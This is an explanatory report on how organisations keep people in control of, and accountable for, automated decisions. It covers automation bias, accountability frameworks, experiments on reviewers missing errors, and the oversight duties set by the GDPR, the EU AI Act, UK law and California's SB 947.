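# Organisational culture and practices that keep people in control of automated decisions and accountable for them

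## What does it mean for people to stay in charge of an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or recommends one to an official or employee. Public agencies use such systems to calculate benefits, to pick out possible fraud and to estimate whether a suspect will offend again. Companies use them to rank job applicants and to grant or refuse credit. Some of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases. Others apply fixed rules that somebody wrote down, for instance that a household above a certain income gets no housing support. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds, and sensibly so, since a mistaken fixed rule goes wrong in every case to which it applies. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, checks how the EU's own institutions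 handle personal data.)

A deployer is the organisation that uses a system, rather than the vendor or developer that built it. Deployers commonly promise human oversight, meaning that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can intervene. A reviewer is an employee who checks an output before or after it takes effect. When a reviewer's decision departs from the output, it is called an override. How much control reviewers actually have depends largely on how the deployer arranges their work.

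A hypothetical benefits office has 10 reviewers and issues 10,000 automated decisions a month, of which 4% are wrong. Nobody knows in advance which ones. If the reviewers check everything, each of them handles 1,000 decisions a month, or about 50 a working day, of which two on average are wrong. The reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that they correct, and their false override rate is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Because 9,600 decisions are correct and only 400 are wrong, a one-point rise in the catch rate fixes 4 more decisions, while a one-point rise in the false override rate spoils 96 more. Reviewers who caught half of the errors and wrongly changed 2% of the correct decisions would fix 200 decisions and spoil 192.

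### When a recommendation works as a decision

Software can shape a decision even when an official signs it. Many deployers would say that their system decides nothing in such cases, but the EDPS lists this among the flawed assumptions about oversight. Before the official sees anything, the software has selected the data that count, drawn inferences from them and reduced the possible outcomes to one suggestion or a short list. The official may then accept the suggestion mainly because it came from the system. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it makes the whole process close to automated. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner.

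The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017. The tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the score. It relies on observers for this and gives no figure for how often officers departed from the tool. Frequent agreement would not prove that officers deferred to the tool, because they would also often agree with one that was usually right. The EDPS does not class every recommendation as an automated decision, but where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the decision is automated and to organise oversight as though the system acted alone. In the benefits office, where 400 outputs a month are wrong, ten overrides a month would be enough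 to justify that presumption.

### Three positions for a person

A person can approve each case, so that no decision takes effect without a signature. Somebody then sees every wrong decision, but has to go through those 50 files a day.

Alternatively, decisions take effect automatically while a person monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. This saves labour, but that person needs a signal that shows where to look. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer the cases it cannot handle to a person unless someone has built in a mechanism to do so.

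Or a person can set the system's aims and review totals, such as how many claims the office refuses, how many refusals claimants overturn on appeal, and whether one group fares worse than another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "systemic" oversight and separates it from "real-time" oversight, in which people intervene in single outputs. Systemic oversight works largely with aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and changes the system, the task or the organisation. The paper adds a "compliance" layer, in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained because of patient reports.

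Some errors are visible only across many cases. A refusal based on a misreading of irregular earnings may look reasonable on its own, and only a count would show that seasonal workers lose their benefit far more often than other people. But the count comes too late for people who have already been refused. This is a good reason to accept the view of Gaube and colleagues that effective oversight often needs several layers at once, and that somebody has to assign people to each layer and train them.

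### Four conditions, and who supplies them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. People can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). Whichever of these positions a person holds, their oversight is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions to a degree that suits the context.

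Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. The organisation supplies nearly all of it by providing an override function that works, a rule that the override stands, and enough time to use it before the decision goes out. It may also give front-line employees stop authority, the right to halt a whole system without reprisal when they suspect a systematic fault. The individual mostly adds skill in using these means. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing or a workplace that ignores people's interventions by default. The grading of English school examinations in 2020 came close to this. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

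Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The reviewer and the deployer contribute more evenly here. The reviewer brings knowledge of the field and must also make the effort to look. An experienced physician, for example, can tell more readily than a novice that a diagnosis is wrong. The deployer provides the case file alongside the score, some account of how the system reached its output, time to read both, and training that includes examples of the system's errors.

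Self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, depends on working conditions as well as on the person. Conscientious people have more of it, but Sterz and colleagues include among their examples a monitoring job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A reviewer cannot fix that by trying harder, and it is up to the employer to settle shift lengths, breaks and the variety of the work.

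The last condition is that the person intends to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist overseer of university admissions who overrules the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly fails this condition, however much power and knowledge he has. The intention has to come from the individual, but the organisation can avoid giving decent people reasons to act against it. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must check that a hiring system is fair but has also been told to invite only the best candidates. A benefits reviewer whose appraisal depends on the number of files closed faces a similar conflict. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but if only overrides require a written report, some reviewers will let an error pass to avoid writing one.

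Sterz and colleagues sort the factors that help or hinder human oversight into technical design, the individual and the environment. They list training and exhaustion under "the individual", but an employer has considerable influence over both, so more depends on the deployer than the headings suggest. They acknowledge that their account is limited because words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, and they leave open how much of each condition a given context requires. The list helps a deployer find out what is missing, but it does not show what proportion of errors people would catch.

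### Accountability and the problem of many hands

A reviewer can meet all four conditions without ever having to explain a decision to anyone. The obligation to explain is the core of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a parliament. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still secures redress because others act on the findings.

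The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing a description of an algorithm is transparency, which a forum needs, but it does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Consulting claimants before the launch is participation, and it happens before there is any conduct to justify. A tribunal that can require the benefits office to give reasons for a refusal, and can overturn it, does count as a forum.

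Suppose the tribunal asks who is responsible for a wrong refusal. A policy team interpreted the statute, a vendor turned the interpretation into code, another agency supplied the income data, a manager set the daily target and a reviewer confirmed the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Bovens distinguishes four ways in which a forum can respond. It can hold the whole organisation to account, without searching for individuals. It can call the person at the top, who then questions those below. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks is hardly defensible outside small collegiate bodies. Finally, it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this morally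 the most adequate, but it requires the forum to establish who did what, which is difficult when so many people were involved.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that holding only the organisation to account has a serious drawback, because it treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused. He proposes that after a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from structural faults, and the organisation should then appoint named people to monitor and correct the structure. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame for the next failure. Thompson developed the proposal from cases of terrorism, an oil spill and a banking crisis, but it fits the benefits office well, where nobody may be responsible for a faulty link between the income data and the code.

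When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a moral crumple zone as a role whose holder takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the sequence began. Less than two weeks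 after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse but argues that they received too much of the blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires three of the four conditions together: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The operators had causal power, since they could and did switch off the pumps, but they lacked epistemic access, so the blame exceeded their responsibility. Elish works from a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her evidence does not show how common the pattern is. Still, a reviewer who signs a refusal after seeing little more than a score is in a comparable position.

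### Control without a person at every case

The opposite failure is that nobody is accountable for a decision. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap, and the principle of "meaningful human control" grew out of attempts to prevent it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control and say that their ideas apply equally to automated decision-making based on machine learning.

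Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the relevant facts had been different, its output would have changed to match. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have counted a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system that used postcodes to detect fraud might score well for a while and still fail the tracking condition, because it could not distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones in the same postcode.

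The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely but is still responsible because he chose to drink. Likewise, if a reviewer had no means of spotting an error, responsibility may trace back to the designer or manager who failed to provide it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give operators a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible.

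On this account, a human signature on every case is neither enough for control nor always necessary. A system that never stops for approval could still be under human control if it tracked the right reasons and its outcomes could be traced to a person. But the legislator, the office's managers and the claimants may disagree about which reasons are the right ones for deciding a benefit claim, and the theory provides no way to settle that disagreement. Control also does not guarantee a decent result, since a system can track a harsh policy accurately.

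### Practice, culture and the organisation in the loop

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, observes that management's regulations take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. An organisational practice is a recurring way of working that an outsider can observe, such as a workload limit or a weekly meeting about overrides. Organisational culture is the shared expectation about what the organisation rewards, tolerates and punishes, which may differ from the written rules. In the benefits office, the rule might be that reviewers may override any decision, while in practice a team leader reopens every override. The culture might be that reviewers expect to have to explain their figures, because they all know who had to last month. Practice and culture shape each other, and Herrmann doubts that managers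 can simply decree either, since both grow out of habit and informal talk. Managers can still decide on workloads, meetings and who has access to what, and those decisions influence other practices and the culture.

Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer therefore argue for keeping the organisation in the loop, not only a person. They object that research on human control of AI mostly covers either one user at one screen or society at large, and leaves out the level in between, where departments negotiate what happens to an output. Their evidence comes from two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when industrial machines will fail. Specialists interpreted the outputs together, adapted their workflows and refined the rules by which the system improved. Engineers who watch over machines differ from officials who judge claims, so applying these findings to a benefits office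 relies on analogy.

The analogy holds at least for errors that recur. A reviewer who notices that the system has counted a childcare refund as income, and overrides the refusal, has corrected one of the month's 400 errors. The system will make the same mistake next month unless someone collects the overrides, recognises the pattern and has the authority to make the vendor change the rule.

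## Why do people who check automated decisions miss errors?

Reviewers have to notice an error before they can overturn a wrong refusal or report a recurring fault. In the benefits office, each reviewer has to find about two wrong files among the 50 they handle in a day. Most experiments on how well people notice errors come from medicine, where researchers can compare an answer with a known diagnosis. Even experienced people miss many errors, for several reasons that a deployer would have to tackle separately.

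### The output takes the place of the search

To decide a claim unaided, a person has to open the file, work out the household's income and compare it with the limit. Automation bias begins when someone checking a proposed refusal skips these steps and asks only whether the answer seems plausible. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice for infectious-disease doctors, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who concluded from aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have.

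The resulting mistakes are of two kinds, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice although they have information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A benefits reviewer makes an error of commission by confirming a mistaken refusal, and an error of omission by overlooking a mistake in a claim that the software did not flag as suspicious.

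Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for reporting breast images, and showed them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

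| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect the share of errors the radiologists caught, and even the most experienced group missed more than half. But the experiment was artificial. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than real systems are, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also compare the radiologists' results after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals,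 wrong recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

For errors of omission, Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have treated an unmarked image as a clear one. The sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test, but this time the comparison is with the same people working unaided. A deployer whose software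 picks out files for investigation should therefore expect staff to look less carefully at the rest than they would without the software.

It is not clear whether people rely more on advice from machines than on advice from other people. Sánchez reports that when researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell to a similar extent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, raises the possibility that people adopt algorithmic advice more readily than human advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, found the reverse in his experiments on expertise. Deployers need not wait for this question to be settled. If people rely on advice from any source, a second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict will probably rely on that too.

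### Attention falls when faults are rare

Much of the thinking about people who supervise machines goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Drawing on earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

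The half-hour limit does not apply directly to a reviewer who has to act on every file, because that reviewer is busier than an operator watching a dial. The remark about logs does apply, since a reviewer can click "confirm" 50 times a day with as little thought as an operator copying numbers.

Busy people miss errors too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey drew together studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a heavy mental load. The benefits reviewers may have both too much to read and too few errors to keep them looking.

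Better software makes this harder. If the vendor cut the error rate from 4% to 0.4%, each reviewer would meet one wrong file a week instead of two a day. The improvement would be worthwhile, since only 40 decisions a month would be wrong even if nobody checked them. But the checking would probably get worse or cost more to maintain. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton business school, also concludes that as errors become rarer, it costs an organisation more to motivate people to stay vigilant.

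### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge also argues that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them. Mostly they have to watch that the system is working and take over when it is not.

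Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost these skills, and classroom teaching without practice does little to prevent this. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the task takes more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

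When an organisation automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person can, it still asks a person to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the decision follows fully specified rules, the computer can apply them faster, and to more factors, than anyone can follow, so the monitor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is hard to see why it should settle the matter when the monitor's answer differs from the computer's.

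That conclusion is too strong for administrative decisions. Bainbridge's point about following the rules concerns checks in real time, but a benefits reviewer can spend an afternoon on a disputed file if the office allows it. Many faults are also in the data. A clerk doesn't need to be better than the software at arithmetic to see that it has counted a childcare refund as income. The argument is stronger for predictions such as the Durham risk scores, because an officer cannot work out what the correct score would have been.

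*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, argues that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had come close to this view, as she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

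### The first figure people see

A reviewer who reads the whole file may still be misled by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees even after considering other evidence. Suppose the software estimates a claimant's monthly income at 2,400 euros, but the payslips support 1,800. A reviewer who starts from 2,400 and corrects downwards may stop at 2,200. *Stuck on Suggestions* found both anchoring and automation bias among the medical professionals in its pathology experiment.

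The largest experiment on biased hiring advice does not separate the two, but it measured how closely people's choices follow a recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention. Because participants had to pick three, they normally favoured one group by two to one.

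The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them set the bias. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time, both without recommendations and with balanced ones. The figure was 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. In a milder version, the researchers copied the degree of bias they had measured in three real language models. Participants then favoured white candidates about as often as the system did, with no statistically significant difference.

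The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, although experience of hiring made no detectable difference. The four-minute limit was meant to match the pace of real screening. The four serious candidates were equally good, so no individual choice was a mistake. That should worry employers most, because a manager who checked any one shortlist would have found nothing to correct, and the bias would have appeared only in the totals. Yet human review of single applications is a common safeguard. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

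### What long reliance does

All these experiments were short, whereas a reviewer may work with the same system for years. Spatola, a social psychologist, found that assistance designed for immediate efficiency was associated with greater reliance over time, especially when systems gave a direct answer instead of helping people deliberate. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He summarises the experiments without figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

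The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people's first interactions with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. Reviewers may therefore come to see checking as a waste of time if a new system performs well during its first months. Spatola adds that short deadlines and output targets make it reasonable for individuals to defer to the system, because questioning an output takes time and usually proves unnecessary.

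Some field evidence also suggests that unaided skill declines, as Bainbridge predicted. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun to use software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The study covered only procedures that these doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some or all of the fall. Still, the fall appeared within three months and among experienced doctors.

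### Why explanations often fail to help

Showing reviewers the reasons behind an output might help them tell good outputs from bad ones. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this with 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 5 cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with an uninformative statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction, or with relevant rules of thumb for prescribing. Five specialists had rated the possible drugs, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor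 one.

The clinicians' average score was 0.357 unaided and 0.299 with wrong recommendations. It fell to 0.262 when a list of patient features accompanied the wrong recommendations, and this was the only type of explanation with which the score was significantly below the unaided level. This does not prove that the list was worse than no explanation, since clinicians scored 0.298 when wrong recommendations came without one, and the margins of error overlap. But no type of explanation brought the score back to the unaided level. The clinicians also could not rely on their confidence to detect wrong recommendations, because it was about the same whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent.

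A likely reason is that this kind of explanation supports the output without testing it. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, for a patient whose history of hypertensive heart disease made it a poorer choice. Four true facts in favour of a drug may draw attention away from the one against it. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Longer reasoning may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimate was extremely imprecise.

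Explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easier than doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI checks for software vulnerabilities. Spatola, citing an analysis from Stanford, adds that people also need a reason to make the effort. An explanation that names the payslip from which the system took an income figure makes checking easy, because the reviewer can open the payslip and look. One that gives "income pattern" a weight of 0.4 does not, since the reviewer would have to assess the whole claim to know whether that weight was sensible.

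The same distinction may explain why AI helps with some medical tasks and not others. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can inspect a marked area quickly. In a trial with 50 physicians and difficult written cases, access to the language model GPT-4 made no significant difference to diagnostic scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez, who reports both trials, offers this explanation as a hypothesis that neither trial tested.

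### When people ignore good advice

GPT-4 alone scored 92% on those written cases, so the physicians left much of its advantage unused. The antidepressant experiment had the same result. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone, but clinicians who saw its recommendations scored 0.356, almost the same as without them. Correct recommendations brought no significant gain. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn whether the advice was worth following. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The very familiar group was also more confident and slightly less accurate. Yet they tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, so a low opinion of the advice does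 not explain why they followed it less.

Even in the mammography study, when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different grade in about one case in five.

Ignoring a system can be sensible. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which about 88% of alerts were false alarms. Nurses and doctors who stopped responding to the alerts would usually have been right, but would sometimes have missed a patient with sepsis. In other cases people overreact. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw a system make mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

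In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced professionals relied less on the system, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors have the most to gain from correct AI output and the most to lose from wrong output. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), an organisation needs reviewers who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Trusting or distrusting the system in general does not give them that ability.

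### Why warnings are not enough

Many deployers respond to automation bias by telling staff about it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In the hiring experiment, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), school students solved mathematical puzzles, half of which came with wrong advice, and adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time.

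Longer training may do better, but there is little evidence for this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

A warning can change what reviewers believe about a system, but it does not give them more time for each file, make errors more frequent, hide the figure they see first or restore skills they no longer practise. It may also make them suspicious of correct decisions. Suppose a stern reminder raised the catch rate of the benefits office's reviewers from 50% to 60% and their false override rate from 2% to 3%. They would correct 40 more wrong decisions a month and overturn 96 more correct ones.

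## What does the law require, and what does it leave open?

Employers and agencies control most of the conditions that affect whether a reviewer notices errors, and many will not change those conditions unless they are required to. Laws in Europe and the United States now require human involvement in some automated decisions. These laws mostly regulate who the reviewer is, what the organisation records and what it tells the person affected, and none of the main ones sets a minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch.

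### The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Refusing housing support has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office depends largely on whether its decisions are based "solely" on automated processing.

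An organisation cannot escape Article 22 just by having someone click "confirm". In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish authority, AEPD, quotes this warning. If staff routinely apply automated profiles and have no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To count as involved, a person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how far and at what stage people take part. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision, and so is covered by the article, if its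 customer relies decisively on that score.

The AEPD examines the reviewer's formal power to alter the outcome, preparation, independence, diligence and means, including time. In its example, a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, would have to read 21 pages a minute. That is clearly too much, but a benefits reviewer with 50 files a day has a little under ten minutes for each, and the AEPD gives no figure for judging whether that is enough. Its remarks on independence are more useful here. It considers it a warning sign if an organisation limits how many outputs staff may dispute, or if staff are harmed by disputing one.

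*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to facts that the software lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. In another example, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, which can hinder meaningful intervention however well qualified they are. The authority does not assume that more human judgement is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and a request for further information can burden the person who receives it. It also concedes that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful".

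An organisation that claims to be outside Article 22 must be able to show that its reviewers have power, knowledge, time and some real influence on results, but it does not have to show how many errors they catch. If the review counts as meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and the article's safeguards do not apply, so organisations have an incentive to describe their review as favourably as they can. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but its proposal kept the word "solely".

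The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They must show that these safeguards exist, but in most cases they need not justify leaving people out of the original decision. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

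### The EU AI Act and its later dates

The AI Act regulates systems more than decisions. It covers software that infers from its input how to generate an output. A benefits calculator that only applies rules written by officials would therefore usually fall outside the Act, although the GDPR would still apply. The Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment and for judging eligibility for public benefits.

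Article 14 places its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its outputs and interrupt it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments on warnings suggest that awareness alone will do little to counter it.

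Only one provision of the article sets a minimum number of reviewers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the rule that a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

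Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when the deployer carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. That freedom covers daily quotas, shift patterns and appraisal targets. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 26*, deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, inform workers about systems used in their workplace and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Some deployers, including public bodies, must describe their oversight and complaint arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment.

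Article 17 of the Act requires providers, such as the vendor, to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Deployers have no equally explicit duty, so the benefits office could know exactly who is responsible for the model at the vendor but have no record of who is responsible for its own refusals.

None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement start on 2 December 2027, rather than in August 2026 as originally planned. Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation start on 2 August 2028.

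Article 4, on AI literacy, applies now, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) concludes that, for compliance teams, this means documenting training and awareness programmes. The measures must still take account of what staff already know and of the people on whom they will use the system. But a deployer can meet the duty without testing whether training helps its reviewers catch more errors.

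### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947 covers a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers, including public bodies, from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the output. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee receives written notice afterwards and may ask for a description of their data that the system used.

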